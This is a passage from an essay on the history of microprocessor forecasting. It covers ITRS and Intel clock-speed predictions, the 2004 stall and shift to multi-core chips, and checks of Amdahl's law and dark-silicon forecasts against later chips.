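Even the 2007 forecast was too high for desktop chips. Its figure for 2007 was 24% above the fastest chip released by then, and its figure for 2016 was about twice the actual speed. At constant voltage, each shrink of a full chip raises power 1.43-fold, and the roadmap also forecast a 1.25-fold faster clock per generation. To keep power flat, lower voltage and better design would have had to cut it 1.8-fold per generation, or 18-fold over the five generations to 2022. By the 2011 edition, the forecast growth rate was down to about 4% a year, which proved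 accurate. Intel's fastest desktop boost speed rose from 3.9 GHz in 2011 to 5.8 GHz in 2022, or 3.7% a year.

### Intel's forecasts

Intel predicted transistor counts much better than clock speeds. Its 1989 forecast for the year 2000 was 50 million transistors on a chip and a clock of just over 250 MHz. The first Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors. In his 2001 talk, Gelsinger predicted a billion transistors and a clock of 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. Intel's largest desktop chip of that year had about 1.2 billion transistors and a clock of about 3.3 GHz. Both transistor forecasts were within about 20%, but the first clock forecast was too low by a factor of six and the second was too high by a factor of six to nine. The number of transistors depends almost entirely on shrinking and chip area, while gains in clock speed came from several sources that could run out, or speed up, at different times.

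Gelsinger made the clock forecast in the same paper in which he warned of prohibitive power and recommended several ways to improve performance without faster clocks. He justified the forecast by saying there would always be a need for performance. That need gives chipmakers a reason to pursue speed, but it doesn't reduce the heat that faster clocks generate.

By 2002 he had lowered his forecast to 15 GHz desktop chips by 2010, IT World Canada reported from an Intel conference in Tokyo. The fastest Pentium 4 was then about to reach 3 GHz. Intel had also said that the Pentium 4's design could reach about 10 GHz. The 15 GHz forecast was about four times too high, and the 10 GHz figure was 2.6 times the design's final speed.

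At the same event Gelsinger predicted that the processors in phones and other handheld devices would go from 400 MHz to 5 GHz by 2010. He allowed eight years because of power, whereas desktop chips had made a similar jump in four or five. He said Intel could have built a 2 or 3 GHz handheld chip right away, but it would not have made the best use of a one-watt budget. He evidently understood that a power budget sets the best clock speed. Desktop chips, at 75 to 100 watts, had not yet reached the limit of their power budget. Fast phones in 2010 had clocks of about 1 GHz, so this forecast was also too high, even though it allowed for power.

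### A forecast reprinted as data

When people reuse a forecast, they may not label it as one. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) argues that information technology improves exponentially, and it includes a chart of microprocessor clock speed from 1976 to 2016. The book's source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot*, attributes "Data from 1976–1999" to an economics paper by Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport on the prices and quality of personal computers, and "Data from 2001–2016" to the clock table in the ITRS's 2002 update.

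The last 15 years of the 40-year trend were therefore the roadmap's projection, and the final measured point was from 1999. By the time the book appeared, the fastest Pentium 4 had stayed at 3.8 GHz for most of a year. Anyone who used the chart as evidence that clock growth was smooth and would continue was treating the roadmap's assumption as an observation. The note discloses the source, so readers who check it can catch this. They can test any long trend line in the same way, by finding the date of the last measurement and redrawing the line without the points after it.

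### Targets and predictions

Defenders of the roadmap often say its numbers were never predictions, and they have a good point. It was meant to tell makers of equipment and materials what chipmakers would need, early enough for them to develop it. The clock figures helped set the requirements for wiring, transistors and test machines. Allan and colleagues write that the roadmap was put together "in the spirit of a challenge" and that it marks the entries for which no solution is known. Engineers called these entries red bricks.

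But the ITRS was not consistent about this. Allan and colleagues also call it the industry's "best current estimate", and the foreword to the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) says that it "predicts the main trends" 15 years ahead. Kahng, who had to produce some of the numbers, lists "'Requirement' vs. 'Prediction'" among the tensions in the process.

The two kinds of number have different uses. A supplier who prepares for a generation that arrives late has spent money too early. One who isn't ready when it arrives on time may lose the whole generation to a competitor. If the second mistake costs more, it makes sense for the industry to set targets near the fast end of what seems possible, and those targets will be too high more often than too low. The 2000 update did this openly. It considered three schedules for shrinking and based its tables on the "most aggressive" one.

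The transistor figures work in the same way. Peter Zeitzoff, who led the US part of the transistor group, explains in Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008) that the group started with the 17% target and worked out which inventions could meet it. Ordinary flat transistors would fall behind the target in 2009. Transistors built in a very thin layer of silicon would meet it until 2013, and those with several gates until 2019. The schedule needed high-k insulators in 2008, one of the new structures by about 2010, and possibly new channel materials after 2015.

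A forecaster can turn such a target into a rough prediction by estimating the chance that everything on the list arrives on time. If each of the three steps had an independent 80% chance, all three would succeed about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The 80% is only an illustration, but the method shows what the target depends on. It would still not have predicted clock speeds. Intel shipped high-k gates in late 2007 and multi-gate transistors in 2012, both near the schedule, but clock speeds hardly moved because they were limited by power rather than transistor speed.

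Years later, a researcher asked people in the industry whether the large revisions of 2007 meant that the forecasters behind earlier editions had failed to foresee the breakdown, or that they had set ambitious targets until they had to admit defeat. Robert Dennard, whose 1974 paper gave the scaling rule its name, replied that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts". He said that predicting the future is difficult, that betting against Moore's law "was often a losing game", and that Texas Instruments had quit too early.

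Dennard's answer doesn't settle the question, but it explains why engineers who knew about the power problem might still have published the numbers. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, had continued despite many predictions of its end. That record is poor evidence about clock speed, though, because transistor counts kept doubling for years after clock speeds stalled short of the predicted 10 GHz.

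### Ends that did not come

The predicted end of optical lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light, is the best-known false alarm. Around 1980 many engineers expected the technique to stop working at feature sizes of about one micron and looked to X-rays or electron beams to replace it. According to Kahng's summary, the 2001 roadmap extended optical lithography to the 65-nanometre generation, with a next-generation method "approaching". Chipmakers used 193-nanometre light for several generations after that, and began mass production with extreme ultraviolet light only around 2019.

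The standard formula for the finest pattern that light can print shows what the early forecasters missed:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the light-sensitive coating and the design of the mask that carries the pattern.

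| | Late 1970s | About 2010 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 436 nm | 193 nm | 2.3× |
| NA | 0.28 | 1.35 | 4.8× |
| k1 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 2.9× |
| Half-pitch | 1,250 nm | 40 nm | 31× |

One micron looked like a limit to anyone who assumed that wavelength, NA and k1 would stay near their values of the time, but each could still give a large one-time gain. Engineers raised NA above 1, its limit in air, by putting water between the lens and the silicon. For a single exposure k1 can't go below 0.25, so 193-nanometre light in water reaches its limit at about 36 nanometres. Chipmakers got past that limit by splitting each pattern over two or more exposures, which makes each such layer more expensive. Customers saw only smaller transistors and higher prices.

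The roadmap also forecast slower shrinking than chipmakers achieved. The 1994 edition assumed a new generation every three years, but chipmakers delivered one every two. The 1999 edition expected the three-year pace to return and put the 130-nanometre generation in 2002, but it came in 2001. The 2001 edition again forecast a return to the three-year pace, and Kahng's slide on it adds, "but….so we have said before".

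Whether the slowdown came depends on the measure. Intel began selling "22-nanometre" chips in 2012, four years ahead of the 2001 schedule. By then, process names no longer matched the half-pitch, which was about 40 nanometres on those chips. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, a paper on fitting the roadmap's models to real products, reports that density had fallen short of doubling per generation since 2008. The slowdown had therefore partly come, but the process names hid it.

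### Telling a true end from a false alarm

These cases suggest questions that a forecaster could have asked in the early 2000s. The table applies them to optical lithography and processor clock speed.

| Question | Optical lithography, 2001 | Clock speed, early 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| What does the limit apply to? | one combination of light, lens and coating | any silicon transistor at room temperature, and any air-cooled chip |
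| How large a factor is left? | about 3 (130 to 40 nm) before splitting patterns | about 2 in logic depth, which power made unusable |
| What would replace the exhausted part? | several methods in development, each adding to the last | better gates, worth one voltage cut of about a third |
| Does the next step pay? | yes, more transistors per chip | no, each 1% of speed takes well over 3% more power |

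The first question is how general the limit is. When a limit applies to only one material or tool, a well-funded industry often finds a substitute. The leakage slope comes from temperature, so no change of material in an ordinary transistor can remove it. But people easily misjudge how general a limit is. In 2003, tunnelling through the gate insulator looked just as fundamental, but it turned out to be a limit only of silicon dioxide.

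For that reason, the size of the remaining factor matters more than the fact that a limit exists. Lithography had several unused factors, and using one did not exhaust the others. The remaining ways to raise clock speed were a deeper pipeline, a higher supply voltage and a lower threshold voltage. Each adds heat, so a chip already at its cooling limit can use one only by giving up some of another.

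A replacement technology should restore the rate of growth, not just make the next generation of chips possible. Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, 14 times shorter than the 193-nanometre light used before it, which leaves room for several more reductions in transistor size. Better transistor gates, by contrast, could raise clock speed only once.

Chipmakers' actions are often more informative than their publications. Makers who were worried about lithography kept ordering new optical machines. Intel cancelled products in 2004, three years before the roadmap included a power limit, so anyone who waited for the official forecast to change would have been late. But a company can cancel a product for its own reasons, so a cancellation is weak evidence unless other facts support it, as the power arithmetic and the return to longer cycles did here.

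## How chipmakers moved their roadmaps from clock speed to parallelism

When Intel cancelled its next Pentium in May 2004, it could start on an alternative immediately. Researchers had been designing chips with several processors, or cores, since the mid-1990s, and IBM had been selling one since 2001. Gelsinger had listed the main alternatives to a faster clock in the same 2001 talk in which he forecast speeds of 20 to 30 GHz. A company can abandon an old source of gains quickly if it has a replacement ready, so a forecaster needs to know which replacements exist and how far along they are.

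### Alternatives known before the stall

*The Case for a Single-Chip Multiprocessor*, published by Olukotun, Nayfeh and colleagues in 1996, compared two designs for a chip of 430 square millimetres. One had a single large processor that could start six instructions per cycle, and the other had four simple processors that could start two each. A processor that starts several instructions at once has to check which of them depend on each other's results, and the circuits for this grow with the square of the number of instructions it can start per cycle. In the large processor, these circuits took up about 120 square millimetres, while the units that did the calculating took up 70.

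On a program that couldn't be split up, the large processor ran 30% faster than one of the small ones. On programs that programmers could divide into small, closely cooperating parts, it was at most 10% faster than all four together. On programs with large independent parts, or with several programs running at once, the four small processors were 50–100% faster. Olukotun and colleagues gave both designs a 500 MHz clock, although they expected the small processors to reach a higher clock speed. They based their case on chip area and slow wires, so it didn't depend on chips getting too hot.

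Hammond, Nayfeh and Olukotun later compared three ways to use a billion transistors and concluded that several processors on a chip would be the easiest to build and would still perform very well. Others thought each chip should instead hold one strong processor, and that programs able to run in parallel could use several chips despite the slower links between them.

IBM's POWER4 had two processors on one chip, sharing a second-level cache. By IBM's account, the project took nearly five years. *POWER4 System Microarchitecture* (Tendler, Dodson and colleagues, 2001) says that IBM designed the chip for servers, which handle many separate tasks at once, and lists "very high frequency design" among the guiding principles. IBM was therefore still pursuing clock speed when it added a second processor, so POWER4 is poor evidence that its engineers had seen the stall coming.

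Gelsinger's four options came with rough estimates.

| Option | How it works | Gain, according to Gelsinger |
|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose units | circuits built for one kind of work, such as speech or communications | less power than general-purpose logic for the same work |
| Several processors on a chip | each runs its own stream of instructions | nearly in proportion to chip area, on transaction processing |
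| Multithreading | one processor appears to software as two, and works on one stream while the other waits for memory | over 30% more throughput for about 10% more logic |
| Larger caches | fewer waits for main memory | more performance for much less power than extra logic |

Multithreading's extra logic raised maximum power by less than 10%, whereas running the clock 30% faster by raising the voltage would take about 2.2 times the power (1.3 cubed). Otellini (2004), in *Keynote Transcript*, said that Intel had conceived its version, Hyper-Threading, in 1999 as a "seed vehicle" for parallelism and launched it in November 2002. Gelsinger had considered several processors on a chip "more suitable" for servers, but Intel chose that design for desktops in 2004.

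### From Prescott to dual-core chips

Intel launched Prescott on 2 February 2004 at speeds of up to 3.4 GHz. William Siu, who ran Intel's desktop group, said the new design would quickly reach higher frequencies, including 4 GHz by the end of the year (Clark, 2004, *New Pentium Line From Intel Puts Features on Hold*). Analysts expected Prescott's successor, code-named Tejas, within a year. One analyst credited Prescott with advances in cooling that would let PC makers build home entertainment systems (Flynn, 2004, *Intel Hopes Its Latest Chip Drives a New PC Generation*).

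On the same day, Intel (2004) announced a 3.4 GHz Pentium 4 made on the old 130-nanometre process and priced at $417, the same as the fastest Prescott. Prescott's newer process had brought no gain in top speed, and the chip ran hotter.

On 7 May, Intel confirmed that it had cancelled Tejas and Jayhawk, a server chip based on the same design. The engineers working on both moved to dual-core projects. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reported that the change brought dual-core chips forward by 12 to 18 months, and that Sun Microsystems had scrapped its UltraSparc 5 a month earlier in favour of a chip with several cores.

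Intel's president, Paul Otellini, explained the decision to financial analysts on 13 May. He called it "a hard right-hand turn" and said that all of Intel's future processor development would be multi-core, according to CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*. Without it, he said, Intel would have run into a power wall: "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W."

Intel kept its plan for a 4 GHz Pentium 4 for a few more months. Network Computing's *Intel To Delay New Pentium 4* (2004) reported that at the end of July Intel told customers the chip would come in early 2005 instead of late 2004, and that a spokesman said the later date would allow an acceptable volume. Intel cancelled the chip on 14 October. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) reported that the company would stay at 3.8 GHz for the foreseeable future and enlarge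 the cache from one megabyte to two. London (2004), in *Intel cancels plans for faster Pentium chips*, described the decision as the end of a 30-year strategy.

Intel released its first dual-core desktop chips in spring 2005, at clock speeds of up to 3.2 GHz. Each combined two Prescott cores, and the faster versions were rated at 130 watts of heat output, more than the 3.8 GHz single-core chip. Intel had switched to dual-core chips before it had an efficient core for the desktop. That core arrived in 2006 with the Core 2, whose design descended from Intel's laptop chips.

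Otellini replaced the old forecast with a similar one. Intel's processors had become about three times as fast every four years, and he expected multi-core designs to raise that to about ten times, eWeek reported. Extra cores and threads would have to supply the additional factor of about 3.3, which they could do only if software used them.

### Which explanation to believe

Intel first explained the cancellation of Tejas as a business decision, without mentioning heat. Its spokesman Bill Kircos told IT World Canada that the decision was unrelated to any engineering or manufacturing difficulties in getting the chips ready for volume production. He said dual-core chips could arrive sooner than planned, so it made more business sense to go straight to them. He told eWeek that it made no sense to have customers standardise on Tejas just before its dual-core replacement arrived. Six days after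 the cancellation, Otellini cited "thermal considerations".

Both statements can be literally true. A factory may be able to mass-produce a chip that PC makers can't cool at a reasonable cost, and Kircos denied only the production problem. But anyone who relied on his version would have concluded that Intel could still make faster single-core chips if it wanted to.

Otellini's account deserves more weight because he was admitting a weakness in the company's main product and gave a figure that outsiders could check. Clark (2004) reported in *Intel Cancels Work On Its Next Chip For Desktops* that the most powerful Prescott drew 103 watts. If power rises with the cube of the clock speed, taking that chip from 3.4 GHz to the promised 4 GHz needs 103 × (4 ÷ 3.4)³, or about 168 watts. That estimate was too high because Intel improved the chip during the year. The same rule predicts 144 watts for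 a 3.8 GHz Prescott, but Intel rated the actual chip at 115. Scaling up from 115 watts, 4 GHz still takes about 134 watts, or 17% more power for 5% more speed.

Five months later the chief executive, Craig Barrett, gave the same reason in an interview with Gibson (2004), *Intels Barrett*. He said that running ever more transistors faster made the heat "too great", and called the 4 GHz Prescott "the tail end of that architecture".

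Otellini wasn't entirely candid either when he rejected rumours that the 90-nanometre process had problems with heat and leakage. *Intel's Menu Chocked with Dual-Core, Mobile Chips* (Singer, 2004) quotes an analyst who said his denial didn't fit with "hitting a power wall". If heat keeps a company from raising clock speeds and forces it to change its products, the analyst said, "I would call that a form of problem."

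The business reason Kircos gave was probably also true. In InternetNews' *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips*, the analyst Gordon Haff said Intel could most likely have overcome the engineering challenges, but had become confident enough in dual-core chips to switch early. Before cancelling Tejas, Intel had already announced a dual-core version of its Itanium server chip for 2005. Dual-core chips were coming anyway, and heat was the main reason they replaced faster single-core chips when they did.

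### Why two slower cores can beat one fast core

In the power formula P = aCV²f, a second core doubles the capacitance C, so designers have to lower the clock speed f to keep the power constant. They can lower the voltage V in proportion, so each core's power falls with the cube of its clock speed. Two cores then use the same power as the original one if each runs at 79% of the original speed, since 0.79 is the cube root of one half.

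The table applies this to an imaginary chip that gives off 100 watts at 3.8 GHz and 1.40 volts. It leaves out leakage and assumes that the cores don't slow each other down.

| Design | Clock | Voltage | Power | Speed of one program | Total work on two programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One core | 3.8 GHz | 1.40 V | 100 W | 100% | 100% |
| One core, pushed to 150 W | 4.35 GHz | 1.60 V | 150 W | 114% | 114% |
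| Two cores, clock unchanged | 3.8 GHz | 1.40 V | 200 W | 100% | 200% |
| Two cores, voltage unchanged | 1.9 GHz | 1.40 V | 100 W | 50% | 100% |
| Two cores, voltage lowered | 3.0 GHz | 1.11 V | 100 W | 79% | 159% |

Giving the single core another 50 watts makes it 14% faster. The two slower cores do 59% more work with no extra power, but a user who runs only one program will see it run a fifth slower. The fourth row shows that the gain comes entirely from the lower voltage. If the voltage stays at 1.40 volts, each core has to run at half speed, and the second core adds nothing.

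Real chips gain less because their voltage can't fall as far. Between the fastest and slowest settings of the AMD processor in Naffziger's slides, the clock fell by 62% but the voltage by only 21%. If voltage falls linearly with clock speed between those settings, the chip can run at about 1,500 MHz on half of its full 95 watts, counting the leakage estimated earlier, compared with 2,600 MHz at full power. Doubling everything on the chip while holding it to 95 watts would then give only about 16% more total work.

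Designers could improve on this by using a different core. Intel's engineers in Haifa had designed the Pentium M, a laptop chip, from scratch to save power. *Change of Pace* (Clark, 2003) reports that it used less than a third of the power of earlier chips. At 1.7 GHz it performed about as well as earlier laptop chips at 2.4 GHz. Two such cores would have used less than two-thirds of the power of one older chip and could have done up to twice as much work. Much of the gain that people credited to multiple cores therefore came from returning to shorter pipelines, which designers could do only once.

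### What programmers had to change

Otellini presented the extra cores to analysts as a benefit to software developers, who could dedicate one to the user interface, another to graphics and another to security. This approach works for separate tasks, and operating systems could already spread programs over several processors. But a desktop PC runs only a few demanding tasks at a time. To make one large program faster, its programmers would have to split its work across the cores.

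Sutter (2005), who chaired the C++ programming language's standards committee and worked at Microsoft, explained the change to programmers in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, an article in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. Until then, programs had run faster on new computers without any changes to their code. Sutter argued that all the major processor makers had run out of room to raise speed in the traditional ways, so most programs would have to do several things at once to benefit from new chips. He called this the biggest change in software development since object-oriented programming, a method of organising code that had spread in the 1990s.

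Splitting a program into threads, or separate streams of instructions, creates a new kind of error. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter that holds 10. If both read the 10 before either writes its result, both write 11, and the counter ends at 11 instead of 12. The error depends on timing, so a programmer can test the program many times without seeing it. A lock, which lets only one thread use the counter at a time, prevents the error but makes the other thread wait. If two threads each hold a lock that the other needs, both wait forever. According to an article in ACM Queue that year, mainstream developers had been able to ignore such problems for 30 years.

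Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, met for nearly two years to discuss the shift to parallelism and published *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research* in December 2006. The industry planned to double the number of cores with each manufacturing generation while keeping existing programs working. The researchers thought this could work for chips with two to eight processors, but expected diminishing returns at 16 and 32 because of general limits on parallel speed-up. They wanted new hardware and programming methods designed from the start for very large numbers of cores.

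According to Patterson in *Parallel Computing Landscape*, Intel and Microsoft went on to fund a parallel computing centre at Berkeley for five years. By then, Feldman (2007) was describing multicore processors as mainstream in *Our Manycore Future*. Chipmakers had committed to parallel hardware before anyone knew how to write ordinary software for it. Intel and Microsoft were among the companies that most needed a solution, and they were paying academics to look for one.

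### How graphics processors became general-purpose

Graphics processors began as special-purpose hardware, the first option on Gelsinger's list. They calculate the colours of millions of pixels, and most pixels don't depend on each other, so designers can fill the chip with simple arithmetic units that work side by side. Around 2001, makers began to let programmers write short programs that run on each pixel. Researchers soon used these programs for physics and matrix arithmetic by storing their numbers as an image and reading the answer back as another image, but few people wanted to work that way.

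In November 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA alongside its GeForce 8800 graphics chips. CUDA let programmers write general programs for the chips in a version of the C language, without expressing their calculations as graphics operations. The fastest GeForce 8800 had 128 arithmetic units running at 1.35 GHz. Each could do a multiplication and an addition per cycle, for a combined peak of about 346 billion operations per second. A 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 could do at most four such operations per cycle, or about 15 billion per second. The graphics chip therefore had 23 times the peak arithmetic rate at about a third of the clock speed.

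It reached that peak only on work that applied the same steps to large amounts of independent data, which most desktop software didn't do. But programmers in fields such as simulation and image processing already thought about their problems this way and had a strong reason to rewrite their code.

### Signs an outsider could have read

Most of the evidence that clock speeds were stalling appeared in newspapers and product announcements. The table lists this evidence by date, and gives each item a reasonable explanation at the time other than a stall.

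| Date | Public sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | Intel has raised its top desktop speed once this year, against six times in 2002 | most PC buyers no longer need faster chips |
| February 2004 | Prescott uses more power than the chip it replaces and is no faster | new processes often start slowly |
| April 2004 | Sun cancels a fast processor in favour of one with several cores | Sun sells servers, which suit many cores |
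| 7 May 2004 | Intel cancels Tejas and Jayhawk and reassigns their engineers | dual-core chips are ready early |
| 13 May 2004 | Otellini says that Intel would have hit a power wall | none that fits |
| July 2004 | the 4 GHz Pentium 4 slips into 2005 | Intel wants to build up enough stock |
| October 2004 | Intel cancels the 4 GHz part | none that fits |

Power figures were the earliest specific sign. In January 2004, *Intel to Ship New Desktop Chips* (Clark, 2004) still repeated the usual expectation that smaller circuits would use less power. The power rating of Intel's Prescott chip contradicted this as soon as it was published. The drop to one speed increase in 2003 was a more ambiguous sign, because Intel was having great success with laptop chips marketed for their battery life.

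A delay alone is weak evidence of a limit on clock speed. Intel also delayed Dothan, its first 90-nanometre laptop chip, by several months because of manufacturing defects, and the chip still sold well. A delay is stronger evidence when the new chip differs from its predecessor only in clock speed, as the 4 GHz Pentium 4 did, since little else could explain the delay.

Before Otellini spoke, the strongest sign of Intel's shift to parallelism was its transfer of the Tejas team to dual-core projects. Intel was giving up the next design on its high-frequency path. Because a new processor takes years to design (IBM's POWER4 took nearly five), a reversal would have taken years to reach customers. From May 2004, a forecaster could therefore have ruled out 10 GHz desktop chips for several years.

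Other companies' behaviour helped to show that the problem was general. Sun had made the same choice a month earlier, and Bernard Meyerson, chief technologist of IBM's systems group, was saying that "classical scaling is dead", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004). IBM and Sun competed with Intel and used different designs, so a bad design at Intel couldn't explain all three cases.

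## Estimate what the replacement can deliver

By the summer of 2004, an outsider could tell that performance gains would come from extra cores instead of faster clocks. A forecaster could have used Amdahl's law, a formula from the 1960s, to check Otellini's promise of a tenfold gain in four years.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that engineers should improve single processors rather than link many together. Some of the work in almost any program has to happen in order, so extra processors can't speed it up. If f is the share of the running time that programmers can spread over several cores, and N is the number of cores, then

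speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one core, and 95 of those seconds are work that can be split among several cores. On 8 cores the split part takes 11.9 seconds and the rest still takes 5, so the program finishes in 16.9 seconds and runs 5.9 times as fast. The program takes 6.5 seconds on 64 cores and 5.1 seconds on 1,000. Adding cores never shortens the other 5 seconds, so the program can't run more than 20 times as fast as it does on one core.

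| Share that can be split | 8 cores | 64 cores | 1,000 cores | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.9× | 3.8× | 4.0× | 4× |
| 95% | 5.9× | 15.4× | 19.6× | 20× |
| 99% | 7.5× | 39× | 91× | 100× |

For the 95% program, going from 64 cores to 1,000 takes 16 times the hardware and adds 27% to the speed.

To keep Otellini's promise, Intel needed a speedup of about 3.3× from parallelism by 2008, when its better desktop chips had four cores. By the formula, four cores give 3.3× only if at least 93% of a program's running time can be split among them, and few desktop programs of the time came close to that.

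Amdahl's law assumes that people run the same job on a bigger machine. Sun and Chen (2010), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's law in the multicore era*, traced the pessimism of some multicore forecasts to this assumption. A weather service with a faster computer usually runs a more detailed model in the same time, and the extra detail is mostly parallel work. If 95% of the time on a 64-core machine goes to parallel work, one core would need about 61 times as long for the same job (0.05 + 0.95 × 64). The objection is sound for weather models, but it doesn't apply to tasks like opening a spreadsheet, where the user wants the same job done sooner.

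### Cores of different sizes

Chip designers can also choose how large to make each core. In 2008 Mark Hill and Michael Marty added this choice to Amdahl's law. They gave a chip a fixed area, n, measured in units of the smallest useful core, and used Pollack's rule, so a core of area r runs √r times as fast as the smallest one. If all the cores have the same size,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f)/√r + f × √r/n)

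The first term is the serial work, which runs faster on a larger core, and the second is the parallel work, which runs faster on many small cores. The table shows the results for a 95% parallel program on a chip with room for 64 small cores.

| Chip | Speed on serial work | Speed on parallel work | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 small cores | 1 | 64 | 15.4× |
| 16 cores of area 4 | 2 | 32 | 18.3× |
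| 4 cores of area 16 | 4 | 16 | 13.9× |
| 1 core of area 16 and 48 small ones | 4 | 52 | 32.5× |
| A chip that can merge all its cores into one and split them again | 8 | 64 | 47.4× |

A chip with one large core and many small ones performs nearly twice as well as the best chip with equal cores. Nobody knows how to build the chip in the last row, but its performance is an upper bound.

Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, compared these results with nine years of products. Phone processors had paired fast cores with small, low-power ones, and AMD sold a chip with four ordinary cores and 512 graphics cores. They saw a partial version of the merging chip in Intel's Turbo mode, which raises the clock of one core while the others are idle. They wrote that their main error was underestimating the end of Dennard scaling, because the 2008 model limited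 chips by area when power was already the scarce resource.

### A forecast for 2024

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) included power in the calculation in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*. They combined three models and asked whether processors in 2024 would be 32 times as fast as those of 2008, the gain that five doublings of the core count would give.

- The device model says how clock speed, power and area change as transistors shrink from 45 to 8 nanometres. They ran it once with the ITRS projections of 2010 and once with more cautious figures from Borkar.
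- The core model says how much power and area a core needs for a given speed. They fitted it to 20 Intel and AMD processors made at 45 nanometres, and kept only the best designs at each speed.
- The multicore model fills a chip with such cores until it runs out of area or power. It then estimates the speed of 12 test programs, known as PARSEC, whose parallel share ranged from 75% to 99.99%.

They limited the cores to 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, matching the budget of Nehalem, a quad-core Intel chip from 2008, and measured every speed-up against that chip.

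Each of the four original Nehalem cores used about 31 watts. By Borkar's figures, the same core at 8 nanometres would run 1.34 times as fast, use 22% of the power and take up about 1/32 of the area. The area of the original four cores would then hold 128, but 125 watts would run only 18. The other 110 would have to stay off, which engineers call dark silicon. On perfectly parallel code, the 18 cores would be about six times as fast as the original four.

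The full model does better than this because it can pick smaller, more efficient cores for each program.

| | ITRS projections | Borkar's projections |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the 8 nm process | 2024 | 2018 |
| Clock compared with 45 nm | 3.85× | 1.34× |
| Average speed-up, best design | 7.9× | 3.7× |
| Growth per year | 16% | 14% |

With the ITRS projections, 21% of the chip would be dark (powered off) at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8. The paper describes the shortfall between 32× and 7.9× as a nearly 24-fold gap, but 24 is the difference between the two figures, and their ratio is about four.

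Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues called the ITRS figures much too optimistic. They gave the example of an Intel laptop chip with a 3.06 GHz clock. Seven years after Intel gave up on 4 GHz, the roadmap's transistor tables still implied that this chip would run at 11.78 GHz at 8 nanometres.

They also tested whether power or parallelism limited the gains more. When they let the chip use up to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still gained no more than about 10×, because too little of their work was parallel. When they kept the power limit and made the programs 99% parallel, most reached only about 15×. Relaxing one limit therefore didn't help much, because the other soon capped the gain.

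*AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) argues that the dark silicon paper confused a physical limit with Amdahl's law and declared the end of parallelism too early. The objection is partly fair, since the dark silicon paper's title refers to the end of multicore scaling in general. But the paper's pessimistic averages were for general-purpose programs. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues applied the same method to ray tracing, a graphics task with very little serial work, the best 8-nanometre chip had 4,864 cores and only 8% dark silicon.

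### How the forecast turned out

The forecast years have passed, so a rough check is possible. The table multiplies three factors: the speedup Amdahl's law gives for extra cores when a program is 95% parallel, the clock speed with all cores busy, and the work done per cycle. It ignores time spent waiting for memory, and the figures for work per cycle are approximate.

| | Quad-core Nehalem, 2008 | Intel Core i9-9900K, 2018 | AMD Ryzen 9 9950X, 2024 |
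|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Clock, all cores busy | 3.2 GHz | 4.7 GHz | about 5 GHz |
| Work per cycle | 1 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 2 to 2.5 |
| Estimated speed-up | 1 | 3.5× to 4× | 8× to 10× |
| Forecast | | 3.7× (Borkar's figures) | 7.9× (ITRS) |

Both forecasts come out close, but the 2024 chip can draw up to 230 watts, against 130 for Nehalem. Clock speed grows roughly with the cube root of power, so limiting the newer chip to 130 watts would cut its speed-up to about 7× to 8.5×. At full power, a perfectly parallel program would gain 12× to 16×, at most half of 32×.

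The match for 2024 is partly luck, because two errors roughly cancelled. The ITRS case assumed that clock speed would nearly quadruple, but it rose by about 60%. The model also assumed that cores would do no more work per cycle on newer processes, but they came to do at least twice as much. The broader finding, that extra cores would fall far short of doubling performance every generation, didn't depend on either assumption.

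The dark share is harder to check, because chipmakers don't publish it and have mostly saved power by running cores more slowly instead of switching some off. Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011), in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, argued that this is the better choice. AMD's largest server processor of 2024 has 192 cores, a peak clock of 3.7 GHz and a guaranteed clock of 2.25 GHz when all the cores are busy. If power rises with the cube of the clock, the power that runs 192 cores at 2.25 GHz would run only 43 at 3.7 GHz, and those 43 would do little more than a third of the work. Real voltages fall less than the cube rule assumes, so the true advantage of running all the cores is smaller.

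Engineers call this approach dim silicon. It was already common by 2018, when *Trends in Processor Architecture* noted that some chips can't reach their single-core voltage with every core active. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) warned that the power limit would soon leave 99% of a chip dark, but this didn't happen. In *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (2013), Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues were more cautious, expecting makers to sell smaller chips before largely dark ones.

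### Core counts

Many researchers expected the number of cores to grow as steadily as clock speed once had. In 2013 Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues described a common belief that chips would reach hundreds or thousands of cores. The table compares the core counts of chips Intel sold with a doubling every two years, starting from Intel's two cores in 2005.

| Year | Doubling every two years | Largest mainstream Intel desktop chip | Largest Intel Xeon server chip |
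|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2011 | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| 2017 | 128 | 6 | 28 |
| 2024 | about 1,450 | 24 | 144 |

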